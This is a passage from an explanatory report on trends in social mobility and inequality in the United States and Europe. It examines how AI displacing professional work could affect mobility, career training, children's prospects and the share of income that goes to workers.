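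Other countries have the linked records that America lacks, so researchers can check the shortcut there. Manduca, Hell and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring absolute income mobility*, tested it in several of these countries and found that it worked well. Its largest errors came from income data that did not represent the whole population, and assumptions about the copula mattered less.

The fall was much larger for children of middle-income and well-off parents than for children of poor ones.

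| Parents' income percentile | Children born in 1940 who out-earned their parents | Children born in 1980 who did |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 94% | 70% |
| 50th | 93% | 45% |
| 90th | 88% | 33% |

The last row also means that two thirds of Americans born in 1980 to parents at the 90th percentile had lower incomes at 30 than their parents had had. This was long before AI could write a legal brief, though children of rich parents always have less room to do better.

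Absolute mobility fell in all 50 states, by 48 percentage points in Michigan and by about 35 in Massachusetts and New York. Nationally, it fell fastest among people born between 1940 and 1964. The decline paused for those born in the late 1960s and early 1970s, who turned 30 during the boom of the late 1990s, and resumed for those born later.

### Slower growth and less equal growth

The economy grew more slowly for the later generation, and more of the growth went to people with high incomes. To separate the two effects, Chetty and colleagues recalculated absolute mobility for Americans born in 1980, changing one factor at a time.

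In the first scenario, GDP per working-age family grows by 2.5% a year between 1980 and 2010, about the rate of 1940 to 1970, instead of the actual 1.5%. Each income group receives the same share of GDP as it did in 2010. The economy would have been about a third larger, but absolute mobility would have risen only from 50% to 62%.

In the second scenario, growth stays at 1.5%, but 30-year-olds at each percentile receive the share of GDP that their counterparts received in 1970. Absolute mobility rises to 80%. Slower growth alone therefore accounts for about 29% of the fall since 1940, and less equal growth alone for about 71%.

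Faster growth raises absolute mobility only a little in the first scenario because much of the extra income goes to a small number of people at the top. If one child received all of it, the share of children who out-earned their parents would barely change, however fast the economy grew. With incomes divided as they were in 2010, the economy would have to grow by more than 5% a year per family to bring absolute mobility back above 80%, far faster than the United States has sustained since the Second World War.

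These scenarios are arithmetic exercises that assume a government could divide income differently without changing how fast the economy grows, which economists dispute. They also use shares of GDP rather than of wages, so a shift of income from pay to profits would count as less equal growth. AI could cause such a shift while also speeding up growth.

### How large the American fall is

Chetty and colleagues' own checks offer some support for the view that the decline is overstated. Official inflation figures may be too high, because statisticians struggle to account for new and better products, and that would make recent incomes look too low. Families have also become smaller, so the same income goes further.

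| What is compared | Born in 1940 | Born in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Family income before tax (main estimate) | 92% | 50% |
| The same, with inflation 0.8 points a year lower | 93% | 59% |
| The same as the main estimate, adjusted for family size | 93% | 60% |
| Family income after taxes and benefits, with both adjustments | 96% | 72% |
| Sons' own income against their fathers' | 95% | 41% |

With every adjustment that favours the younger generation, nearly three in four Americans born in 1984 were better off than their parents at the same age. That share is well above half, but it is still a fall of 24 percentage points. The fall persisted under every reasonable choice of price index and family definition, and when incomes were measured at age 40.

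The last row of the table excludes wives' earnings, which kept many family incomes rising while men's earnings stagnated. The share of daughters who earned more than their fathers fell from 43% for those born in 1940 to 22% for those born in 1960, then rose to 26% for those born in 1984.

Davis and Mazumder's working paper (2017, revised 2022), which uses directly linked families, also finds a decline, though a gentler one. It estimates absolute mobility at 62% for Americans born around 1950 and 52% for those born in the early 1960s.

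### Other rich countries

Absolute mobility did not fall everywhere as it did in the United States. Manduca and colleagues compared seven countries in 2024 and found that about 75% of Norwegians out-earned their parents at age 30, with little change between those born in the 1960s and those born in the 1980s. Sweden also had high and stable rates. *Absolute income mobility and the effect of parent generation inequality* uses records for the full Swedish population and finds that absolute mobility rose between those born in 1972 and those born in 1983, from 72% to 84% for men and from 76% to 86% for women.

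Finland resembles the United States more closely. Only 55% of Finns born in 1990 had higher incomes at 30 than their parents. According to the study's online appendix, the median family income of Finns born in 1963 was about 41,200 euros in their early thirties, 76% more than their parents' 23,400 at the same age. For Finns born in 1990, it was about 49,400 euros, only 8% more than their parents' 45,600. The gap between generations narrowed because the later cohort's parents were much richer than the earlier cohort's, and incomes among people in their early thirties had fallen since the cohorts born in the late 1970s.

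Canada also had low rates, at 58% for people born in 1977 and 57% for those born in 1985. This drop is too small to support a firm conclusion, and the rate rises slightly when the sample includes only children born to parents aged 19 to 26.

A much larger share of children grow up to earn more than their parents in Norway than in America. *Trends in Absolute Income Mobility in North America and Europe* (2021), an earlier version of the study, attributes most of the differences between countries to growth and to the distribution of income, especially the share that goes to young adults. Less of America's growth reached most of its population, although its economy did not grow unusually slowly. How easily children changed income rank mattered little, because whenever one child moves up a rank another moves down.

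Recessions also lower absolute mobility. Dutch absolute mobility was steady at about 78% for people born between 1973 and 1980, then dropped to 68% for those born in 1984, who turned 30 when Dutch unemployment was at its peak after the financial crisis. In Sweden, people born in the mid-1960s had low absolute mobility at age 30, and people born in the mid-1950s had low absolute mobility at 40. Both groups' incomes were measured in the early 1990s, during a severe recession. Absolute mobility can therefore fall by ten percentage points within a few birth years when young adults' incomes are weak. A bad labour market for graduates could lower it in the same way, whether or not AI is the cause.

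Measurement decisions can shift these figures by as much as a recession does:

- **Age.** Dutch records often catch parents a little late. For people born in 1973, comparing the child's income at 30 with the parents' at about 33 gives absolute mobility of 71%. Comparing both at the same age gives 78%.
- **Taxes.** A 2020 draft by Manduca and colleagues, which also covered Denmark, put Danish absolute mobility at 50% before tax for people born in 1982 and above 65% after tax.
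- **Partners.** Among Dutch people born in 1984, 81% of those living with a partner had a higher family income than their parents, compared with 42% of single people. If fewer people live as couples at 30, family-income mobility falls even if nobody's salary changes.

Manduca and colleagues found that dividing income by the number of adults in the family raised measured upward mobility by 8 to 17 points in every country where they could make the adjustment.

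### Whether family background matters more for rank

Relative mobility has to be measured separately from the share of people who out-earn their parents. Chetty and colleagues calculated that 50% of Americans born in 1980 would have out-earned their parents even if children's income ranks had been unrelated to their parents', the same share as actually did. Studies disagree about how relative mobility has changed.

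*The Decline in Intergenerational Mobility after 1980* (Davis and Mazumder, 2026) finds that mobility fell sharply in the United States. It compares two surveys of young Americans, one begun in the 1960s and the other in 1979. People in the first sample were born between 1948 and 1953 and started work around 1970. Those in the second were born between 1961 and 1964 and mostly started work after 1980, when American inequality was rising steeply. The rank-rank slope rose from 0.25 in the first group to 0.36 in the second.

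The rise in the slope widens the average gap between children of parents at the 90th percentile and children of parents at the 10th from 20 percentiles to 29. Given the margin of error, the slope may have increased by as little as 0.05 or as much as 0.16.

Education helps to explain the rise. Davis and Mazumder estimated that, in both groups, children of parents at the 90th percentile of income completed about 2.2 more years of education than children of parents at the 10th, but the income that extra schooling brought increased. Marriage also played a part, because it came to depend more on parents' income, and a spouse usually adds to family income. If higher pay for graduates tied children more closely to their parents' rank, AI might loosen the tie by lowering that pay.

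The increase is much larger for sons, from 0.21 to 0.38, than for daughters, from 0.29 to 0.34, and the daughters' increase is small enough to be chance. The earlier survey stopped following young men in 1981, when they were about 29, but followed the women into their forties. Income at 29 is a poor guide to lifetime income, particularly for people from well-off families, whose earnings often start low and climb for a long time. Measuring income that early therefore makes the link with parents' income look weaker than it is. Davis and Mazumder also measured sons in the later group at 29 so that the two errors would roughly cancel. But if careers had come to start more slowly, the errors would differ in size, and part of the change could be due to timing.

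Tax records show a nearly constant slope for Americans born between 1971 and the early 1980s. This is compatible with the increase that Davis and Mazumder describe, because everyone in the tax data started work after it. Within Davis and Mazumder's own later group, the slope was also flat or falling slightly. The two findings would fit together if relative mobility dropped once, for people who entered work around 1980, and then levelled off.

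Two of the best-known older studies based on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that has followed families since 1968, found no clear trend in mobility. Davis and Mazumder reply that these studies miss people born between 1948 and 1951, among whom the slope was rising fast. One of the studies also has only about 60 sons and 60 daughters per birth year, too few to detect a change of this size. Several newer papers that use the same survey do find a sharp rise in the intergenerational elasticity.

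Jácome, Kuziemko and Naidu (2021), in *Mobility for All*, combined surveys that reach back to people born in the 1910s and estimated each father's income from his occupation, region and race. According to Davis and Mazumder, the elasticity in that study fell for people born up to about 1940, rose again, and has been stable since the 1950s births. But the rank-rank slope seems to have levelled off with the 1940s births, so a jump between 1950 and 1960 seems unlikely. The elasticity also responds to rising inequality, and the evidence for a fall in relative mobility is weaker on the rank-rank slope, which isolates rank.

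Mobility can change within groups even when the national figure is stable. *Changing Opportunity* (Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 million American children. Among white children born between 1978 and 1992, earnings rose for those from high-income families and fell for those from low-income families, widening the gap between them by 30%, according to the *National Trends* page of Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group. Over the same period, Black children's earnings rose at every level of parental income, and the gap between white and Black children from poor families narrowed by 30%.

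### Occupational class

Sociologists usually study mobility by occupation instead of income. They sort jobs into a few classes, such as professional and managerial, intermediate, and working class, and compare each person's class with their parents'. People remember their parents' jobs better than their parents' salaries, so this approach can cover earlier periods. It also comes closest to measuring what the displacement of professional work would directly change.

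In *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality*, Wodtke, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed this approach for Americans born between 1945 and 1990. They studied "movement", or how often children end up in a different class from their parents, and "memory", or how long a family's starting class would keep influencing its descendants. No survey follows enough families for several generations to measure memory directly, so they assumed that the pattern between one pair of generations repeats and traced imaginary families forward.

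An Italian table of the same kind, from *Occupational Mobility* (2021), illustrates the method. In its first birth cohort, 57% of children from the upper class stayed in it, while 9% of children from the working class reached it, a gap of 48 points. If the pattern repeated in later generations, 40% of the upper-class families' grandchildren and 17% of the working-class families' would be upper class, a gap of about 22 points. Among great-grandchildren the gap would be about 10 points. A slower decline would mean that family origins affected class for more generations.

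In the United States, Wodtke and colleagues find that neither movement nor memory has changed much overall. But people from the top and bottom classes have become more likely to stay in the class they started in, and people from the middle classes less likely. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where several of the researchers work, describes the evidence for these separate trends as suggestive. Wodtke and colleagues call earlier evidence on recent cohorts limited and inconsistent.

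This stability may be consistent with the rise in the rank-rank slope. If a lawyer's daughter becomes a lawyer and a clerk's son becomes a clerk, class mobility is the same whether lawyers earn slightly more than clerks or several times as much. But if graduates' and non-graduates' incomes used to overlap and then drew apart, the lawyer's daughter would rise in income rank and the clerk's son would fall. The rank-rank slope could then increase without any change in who enters which class.

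### The growth of professional jobs

The long expansion of professional and managerial work after the Second World War let many people move up without anyone else having to move down. Sociologists call this structural mobility, to distinguish it from exchange mobility, in which people swap places within a fixed set of jobs.

The Italian study estimates the two separately. In the first cohort, 9% of working-class children reached the upper class. The study estimates that none would have if the mix of jobs had stayed the same, so it attributes all of this upward mobility to growth in upper-class jobs.

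A hypothetical example shows what happens when such growth ends. In a group of 30 families with one child each, a professional's child always has a two-in-three chance of getting a professional job, and anyone else's child has a one-in-three chance.

| | Professional parents | Professional children | Children who move up | Children who move down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional jobs double | 6 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
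| Professional jobs stay constant | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Ten children change class whether professional jobs are growing or have stopped growing. Each child's chances, given the parents' class, are also the same in both cases, so society is no more closed when growth stops. But while professional jobs are growing, eight of the ten children rise and two fall, and when growth stops, five rise and five fall. Downward moves become more common partly because more children now start in professional homes and so have a professional position to lose.

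Britain seems to have followed a similar path. *Occupational Mobility* summarises research on the period from the end of the war to the early twenty-first century, which found that total class mobility stayed stable while upward mobility fell and downward mobility rose. It also reports a 2019 study by the sociologist Richard Breen, who found falling upward and rising downward mobility among people born between 1960 and 1980 in Germany, France, Sweden and the Netherlands. Absolute income mobility in Sweden was high over much of the same period, so Swedes could earn more than their parents while being less likely to rise into a higher class.

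In the United States, too, the shift from manufacturing to professional and service jobs has slowed in recent decades, so fewer people move up just because the economy is changing. Wodtke and colleagues find that exchange mobility has increased at about the same rate as this structural mobility has fallen, so total mobility has stayed level. The two kinds of mobility may feel quite different to the people involved, since more exchange means that one family's gain is more often another's loss.

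Relative income mobility has also fallen in Germany. 190researchblog's *Social Mobility in Germany* reports that the link between parents' and children's incomes strengthened for people born in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as inequality rose. It suggests that cuts to student grants in the 1990s may have contributed. If so, the decline was partly a result of policy and not only of the job market.

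### What "stalled mobility" can fairly mean

Trends in social mobility differ by country and by measure, though politicians and commentators often speak of "stalled mobility" as a single fact. American absolute income mobility fell by somewhere between 24 and 42 percentage points over four decades of births. For American relative mobility, the best-supported claim is that it dropped once, among people who started work around 1980, and even that is disputed. In Britain and much of western Europe, growth in the number of positions at the top of the class structure has stalled. In Norway, absolute mobility has not stalled.

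Generative AI cannot have caused any of these trends. Americans born in 1984 turned 30 in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released, and those born in 1992, the youngest in "Changing Opportunity", turned 30 in 2022, the year of its release. The young workers whose hiring AI may already have slowed will not turn 30 until the early 2030s.

When their figures arrive, a low rate of upward mobility will not be enough to show that AI is responsible, because upward moves were already becoming rarer for unrelated reasons. A recession in the late 2020s could also cause a drop like the Dutch one. Stronger evidence would be a sudden break from the earlier trend that was concentrated among people in the most exposed professions and persisted after the wider economy recovered.

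## How fewer professional jobs would change social mobility

AI could lower social mobility by reducing the number of professional jobs, damaging people's early careers, or harming the children of professionals who lose their jobs. The effect of fewer jobs is mostly arithmetic, but the evidence on careers and children comes from recessions, industrial robots and earlier computers, and only part of it applies to professionals.

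### Fewer posts to fill

Suppose there are 100 families with one child each, and 30 of the families are professional. If the next generation has 40 professional jobs and professionals' children get 18 of them, 22 children from the other 70 families move up into the remaining jobs, and 12 professionals' children move down.

The odds ratio measures how much family background counts in this competition. Among professionals' children, 18 get a professional post and 12 do not. Among the others, 22 do and 48 do not. The ratio is

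(18 ÷ 12) ÷ (22 ÷ 48) ≈ 3.3

Sociologists use the odds ratio to measure relative mobility because it can stay the same while the number of professional jobs changes. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that background made no difference. The table shows what happens if AI leaves fewer professional jobs, with figures rounded to the nearest half child.

| Professional posts | Odds ratio | Children who move up | Children who move down |
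|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.3 | 22 | 12 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 25 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 25 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

When the number of professional jobs drops from 40 to 25 and the odds ratio stays at 3.3, relative mobility does not change, but absolute mobility worsens for both groups. The share of professionals' children who move down rises from 40% to 58%, and the share of other children who move up falls from 31% to 18%.

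The number of children who move up minus the number who move down always equals the change in the number of professional posts. If the parents held 30 posts and the children have 25, five more children must move down than up, however fair the competition is. Scholarships and open recruitment can change which children get the 25 posts, but not that difference. In the last row, professional families defend their position more successfully, so fewer of their children move down and fewer outsiders move up.

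Most forecasts imply a much smaller loss than 15 of 40 posts. Even in the extreme scenario in Anthropic's model, cognitive employment falls by a little over a fifth by 2030. If the number of posts fell by a fifth, from 40 to 32, about 17 children would move up and 15 would move down.

But a small cut in professional jobs may fall mostly on people just starting work, if firms shrink by hiring less. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites French contract data that fit this pattern, with less hiring and fewer terminations among young workers in highly exposed jobs.

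Suppose a country has 1,000 professionals with 40-year careers, so 25 retire each year. Employers want to shrink the total by 4% in four years, as in Anthropic's middle scenario, without dismissing anyone. They would replace only 15 of the 25 retirees each year, so openings for new graduates would fall by 40%, slightly more than the drop from 40 posts to 25 in the table. If another 25 people a year left for other occupations, the fall would be 20%. A modest decline in professional employment could therefore badly hurt people born in a few particular years, even if hiring recovered afterwards.

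The table shows the number of posts but not their pay. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive work rises by about a third, so a solicitor's daughter who became an electrician would move down in class but might earn more than she would have as a junior solicitor. Class mobility could therefore fall much further than income mobility.

### How junior work pays for training

Whether the unlucky graduates catch up depends on what they miss by starting late or in a worse job. Firms hesitate to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. Junior work avoids this problem when clients' fees for it cover the cost of the training. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. AI can now do much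 of that review.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out when such a bargain survives. The result depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

Training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained professional produces more than e (about 2.72) times what a novice must produce to beat AI. Suppose a novice has to produce $100 of work an hour to beat AI and a fully trained lawyer produces $400. The ratio is 4, so the guarantee holds. If AI improves until a novice must produce $200, the ratio drops to 2 and the guarantee disappears. But if the better AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to $600, the ratio is 3 and the guarantee returns. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes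 this as a race between the floor and the ceiling of junior work.

When the ratio is below e, seniors have less knowledge to sell and the training period shrinks. Training does not end at once, but further advances in AI could then make the whole career unviable.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that automation could do harm even if every graduate still finds a job. In the paper's model, people start as novices and later become experts. Each expert needs a certain number of novices to do the routine work that machines cannot do, and novices acquire the skill of the expert they work beside.

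In Ide's numerical illustration, each expert hires 1.7 novices. There are as many novices as experts, so the best 59% of experts (1 ÷ 1.7) employ all the novices, and the rest hire nobody. Then machines take over more routine work and each expert needs only 1.2 novices. Every novice still has a job, but now 83% of experts (1 ÷ 1.2) are hiring, so more novices learn from weaker experts and have less to teach when their own turn comes. Skill in the economy grows each period by a factor of

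(novices per expert)^θ

where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. With Ide's θ of 0.5, growth drops from about 30% per period to about 10%. Output jumps by 68% when the machines arrive, because they do the routine work better and more experts can produce. Three periods later it is slightly lower than it would have been without them. Ide chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast anything.

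In the model, novices would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skills. They can offer only their labour, which automation makes less valuable.

All novices in the model start out equally poor, so the model cannot show which families get the best places. In real life, some parents can support a child through an unpaid internship or pay for another degree. If junior work no longer pays for training, parents' money would probably matter more, and the odds ratio between professional and other families would rise, as in the last row of the table. Neither paper tests this.

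Several things could offset the harm. If machines save experts enough time, experts can run more projects and take on more novices in total. New tasks that need people would also help, and novices would lose little if the automated work taught them nothing. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than these offsetting effects.

The loss may also be modest. *Learning by Doing* (2025), a sceptical post from the American Enterprise Institute, cites estimates by Ide that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would slow American growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% would slow it by more than 0.3 points. The post objects that nobody can foresee AI's effects over a century, the period Ide used for his largest estimated loss. Over a 30-year generation, losing 0.3 points a year would leave incomes about 9% lower than they would otherwise be. In the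 first section's model, that would reduce the share of children who out-earn their parents from 72% to about 68%.

### Lasting harm from a bad start

Economists call the lasting damage from a poor first job scarring. Ide summarises three studies of scarring, none of them about AI. Oyer found in 2006 that new economists who looked for academic posts when the job market was weak started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output. Arellano-Bover, using Spanish administrative records, found in 2024 that people who happened to have better access to large employers for their first job earned more for years afterwards, partly because they seem to have learned more there. His 2022 study found that people who entered work when the economy was weak got more formal education but had lower skills as adults.

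Academic economists are the only professionals these studies examine separately, and a recession differs from a permanent change in hiring. People who graduate in a recession later compete with people who started in better years. If AI permanently cut junior hiring, later graduates would start out just as badly, so the gap between birth years might shrink while all these graduates did worse than their parents' generation.

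No one has yet followed graduates from AI-exposed occupations into their first jobs and beyond. Ide mentions press reports that some are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. That would fit his model, but it could equally happen in any year when hiring is slow.

Employers may also replace lost entry-level jobs with new ones. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a career in outsourced customer service that starts with handling calls and progresses through checking the quality of work to designing AI conversations. Juniors would build judgement by correcting AI's output. It is unclear whether firms will pay for this or hire fewer juniors and try to find experienced people elsewhere. *Beyond Automation* (2025) cites Muehlemann's finding that firms adopting AI offer more apprenticeships, but also cites a fall of about 13% in junior hiring. Both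 could be true if firms train more apprentices in some occupations while hiring fewer graduates in others.

### Careers that stall later

Machines can also make promotion less likely for people who already have a job. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) used more than 18 million American CVs to estimate the "career value" of an occupation, which is the lifetime income that a person in that job and place can expect, including income from the better jobs it tends to lead to. One more industrial robot per 1,000 workers in an area lowered career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages caused about two thirds of the loss, and fewer moves into better-paid occupations caused the rest.

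In the robot estimates, college graduates lost about as much as everyone else. But the estimates compare areas, so they include graduates whose own work no robot could do. People with 6 to 20 years' experience lost the most, while those with five years or less lost less, perhaps because they could still change careers. In the American payroll data on AI, by contrast, the youngest workers have done worst so far. Petrova and colleagues think AI could also harm people who would normally move up through the jobs it displaces, but they see no major disruption yet.

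Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, argue that workers in declining, AI-exposed occupations are already stuck. They used American survey data from 2018 to 2024 on people's current job and their main job the year before. They limited the sample to people whose earlier occupation had a high AI exposure score, and used official ten-year projections to class occupations as growing, stable or declining. According to the abstract, workers in declining occupations were 5.2 times as likely to switch to another declining occupation as to a growing one.

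The figure of 5.2 does not mean that. It comes from two odds ratios, each of which compares people who left declining occupations with people who left stable ones. The odds of entering a declining occupation rather than a stable one were 2.44 times as high for people from declining occupations. Their odds of entering a growing occupation rather than a stable one were 0.47 times as high. Then

2.44 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 5.2

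The figure of 5.2 is a ratio of odds ratios, adjusted for workers' characteristics and the size of the occupations they could move to. The unadjusted shares differ much less.

| People who left | Entered a declining occupation | Entered a stable one | Entered a growing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declining occupation | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| A stable occupation | 23% | 47% | 29% |

People who left declining occupations were about 1.4 times as likely to enter another declining one as a growing one. Repeating the double comparison with these shares gives about 1.7 instead of 5.2. People do tend to move from one declining occupation to another, but well over half of those who left one moved to a stable or growing one.

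Song and colleagues also estimate that 70% of people who moved from one declining occupation to another moved sideways or down. They counted a move as upward only if the typical pay in the new occupation was at least 5% higher. The estimate is for white workers aged 35 to 56 with only a high-school diploma, so it does not describe lawyers or analysts. In a separate estimate for the same group, 41% of people who left declining occupations moved up, compared with 34% of those who left stable occupations and 31% of those who left growing ones.

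The AI-exposed occupations projected to shrink include data entry, telemarketing and legal secretarial work, while software developers and data scientists are among those projected to grow. Song and colleagues also left out occupations with low AI exposure, so they cannot tell whether AI or something else makes people move between declining jobs, and most of their data predate ChatGPT. Their study is better evidence about office clerks in a changing economy than about displaced professionals.

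### Children of displaced parents

Parents who lose income or status may also have less to pass on. *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change* (Heyman and Olsson, 2022) studied this using Swedish population registers, starting with 565,297 parents who were working in 1990 and had children aged 7 to 15. It measured the children's earnings between 2015 and 2019, when they were about 38.

A parent's exposure to robots depended on how closely the tasks in their occupation resembled those in robot patents and on how many robots their industry installed between 1994 and 2004. Heyman and Olsson matched each parent in an industry that added many robots with a parent in one that added few. Matched parents were of the same sex and level of education, with similar earnings, age and type of employer. This left 166,758 parents. To reduce the risk that a Swedish boom or slump in an industry explained the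 results, they also predicted Swedish robot adoption from adoption in the same industries abroad.

Among parents in robot-exposed occupations, the link between parents' and children's earnings ranks was about 25% stronger in industries that adopted many robots. For parents in other occupations, the industry made no significant difference. Children whose exposed parents were in the bottom quarter of earners were 2.4 percentage points (about a seventh) less likely to reach the top quarter.

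Children from low-income families had lower school grades, went to university less often and were more likely to be unemployed as adults. Their parents had lost earnings and were more likely to leave the labour force or take sick leave. Children from high-income families showed none of these effects.

Heyman and Olsson suggest in a later summary, *When Robots Enter the Workplace*, that richer households can soften the effects of robot adoption on their children. But in their estimates, exposed parents in the top quarter of earners gained income when their industry adopted robots, so the study cannot show what happens to the children of well-paid parents who lose their positions. Only about 5% of the matched parents had a university education, which makes it even harder to apply the results to professionals.

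A laid-off lawyer usually has savings, and her children may already have a good education, but she also has more income and status to lose than a machine operator. Heyman and Olsson cite research that links parents' job loss to worse school results and worse outcomes in adulthood. The risk to her children is therefore plausible, but the robot study does not measure it.

In Sweden, robots lowered relative mobility by hurting poor families, which tied children more closely to their parents' rank. Harm to the children of well-off professionals would loosen that tie and so raise relative mobility.

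Nineteenth-century shoemakers may be a closer parallel to professionals, since they could pass a skilled occupation on to their children. According to Petrova and colleagues, shoemakers displaced by machines permanently lost earnings, and their children, who could no longer follow them into the trade, had worse careers too. Heyman and Olsson found that Swedish children also tended to enter work like their parents', but this did not explain why the harm fell on poor families. Inherited careers might matter more among lawyers and doctors.

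### When technology opens doors

New technology can also help people from less advantaged families. *Computers as Stepping Stones?* (Arntz, Lipowski and colleagues, 2025) studies the spread of computers and computer-controlled machines in West Germany, where the share of workers whose main tool was computer-based rose from 7% to 38% between 1986 and 1999.

Workers whose parents had little education once earned between 5% and 9% less than equally qualified colleagues with educated parents, but by the 2000s that gap had practically disappeared. Wages and employment for well-qualified workers with less-educated parents rose most in the occupations that adopted computers fastest.

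Arntz and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which

productivity = skill × technology + family background

Family background includes contacts and knowledge of the occupation picked up at home. Better technology makes skill count for more, so background makes up a smaller part of a worker's productivity. For example, suppose productivity equals technology times skill, plus background, and two workers both have a skill of 1 but backgrounds of 1 and 0.8. When technology is 1, their productivity is 2.0 and 1.8, a gap of 10%. When technology is 3, it is 4.0 and 3.8, a gap of 5%.

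The gains from computers went to people who had already overcome the largest obstacle, the exam that qualifies Germans for university. Arntz and colleagues found no clear effect for workers who had not passed it, and in 1989 only 19% of workers with less-educated parents had passed it.

Whether AI does the same depends on whether it makes skilled people more productive or replaces their skill, because the German result relies on technology and skill working together. If AI does the skilled part of the job, skill counts for less, which has the same effect in the formula as lowering the technology level. Lowering it to 0.5 widens the gap between the two workers to 13%. A graduate with no contacts has less to offer when subject knowledge is no longer scarce.

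On the other hand, AI could reduce the training that people need to enter a profession. Ide cites a study in which customer-support staff resolved 15% more problems with AI assistants, and models in which automation makes an occupation easier to enter. In his work with Talamàs, AI that assists people mostly benefits those who know least, while AI that works on its own mostly benefits those who know most. Access to professional work could widen with AI assistants and narrow as firms hand whole tasks to AI agents.

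When a profession becomes easier to enter, it will usually pay less, because more people can do the job. If training to be a lawyer took one year instead of five, more children from poor families might become lawyers, but they would not rise as far by doing so. They would move up in class, but their income might rise only slightly.

Professions also differ in how open they are to people from working-class families. Arntz and colleagues cite British research showing that these people face lower barriers and smaller pay penalties in technical professions, such as engineering and IT, than in law and medicine. Software developers are highly exposed to AI, and lawyers are much less so. If AI displaces the most exposed workers first, it will start by shrinking some of the professions that have been easiest for working-class people to enter.

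## What AI could do to income and wealth inequality

Professionals earn more than most workers, so AI that displaces them could narrow the gap in pay. Total inequality could still rise if the money firms save goes to their owners, because a small minority of people own most business capital. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) model of Britain, pay becomes slightly more equal and wealth much less equal. Models that cover only pay give conflicting results on whether AI narrows or widens the pay gap.

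### Ten people and one pay cut

Take an economy of ten people, with incomes in thousands. Six workers earn 40 each, three professionals earn 100 each, and one owner receives 160 in profits. To get the Gini coefficient, add up the income gaps between every pair of people and divide by ten times the total income:

(18 × 60 + 6 × 120 + 3 × 60) ÷ (10 × 700) ≈ 0.28

In a group of six workers, three professionals and one owner, 18 pairs consist of a worker and a professional, 6 of a worker and the owner, and 3 of a professional and the owner. If AI lets firms cut each professional's pay from 100 to 70, the total saving is 90. That saving could reach everyone through lower prices or government benefits, or the owner could keep it.

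| | Each worker | Each professional | Owner | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 100 | 160 | 0.28 |
| Pay cut, all ten share the saving | 49 | 79 | 169 | 0.22 |
| Pay cut, the owner keeps the saving | 40 | 70 | 250 | 0.33 |

Among the nine people who work, the Gini coefficient for pay falls from 0.22 to 0.13 whoever gets the saving. Total inequality depends on how the ten people divide the saving. It rises if the owner keeps more than about 56% of the 90 saved and all ten share the rest equally.

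Losing a job can raise inequality where a pay cut would lower it. If one professional becomes unemployed and all ten people share the saving of 100, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.31, because her income falls to 10. If she instead takes a job that pays 40 and all ten share the saving of 60, it falls to 0.26. Displacement is therefore more likely to narrow inequality when professionals find other work quickly.

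### Workers' share of income

US workers received 53.0% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, on a Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

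Most of the decline in workers' share of income came before generative AI. Their share in the non-farm business sector was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring and capital spending. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer firms. He notes that a few firms also gained first in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. AI might not repeat that pattern.

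Small changes in these figures mean little. Roytburg gave the second-quarter share as 52.8%, which is below the later "record" low of 53.0%. The government revised its data in between, and in the revised data the third quarter is the lowest.

AI could lower the labour share without destroying any jobs if pay grew slightly more slowly than productivity for long enough. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1%, while hourly pay rose by 1.0% after consumer price inflation. If those rates continued for ten years, and firms' prices rose in line with consumer prices, the labour share would fall from 53% to below 48%.

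### Whose pay AI raises

Exposure scores apply to whole occupations, but two people in the same occupation can fare very differently. In Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, each occupation combines several tasks, and each worker is better at some than at others. Leaving out luck, a worker's pay is

log pay = general level of the occupation + sum of (time share of each task × skill at that task)

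Suppose lawyers spend 20% of their time processing documents and 80% on clients and other work. One lawyer has a skill of 1.0 at documents and 0.5 at the rest, and another has 0.2 and 0.7. They earn the same, because

0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6

If AI takes over the documents, both lawyers spend all their time on the other work. Their totals become 0.5 and 0.7, so the second now earns about 22% more than the first.

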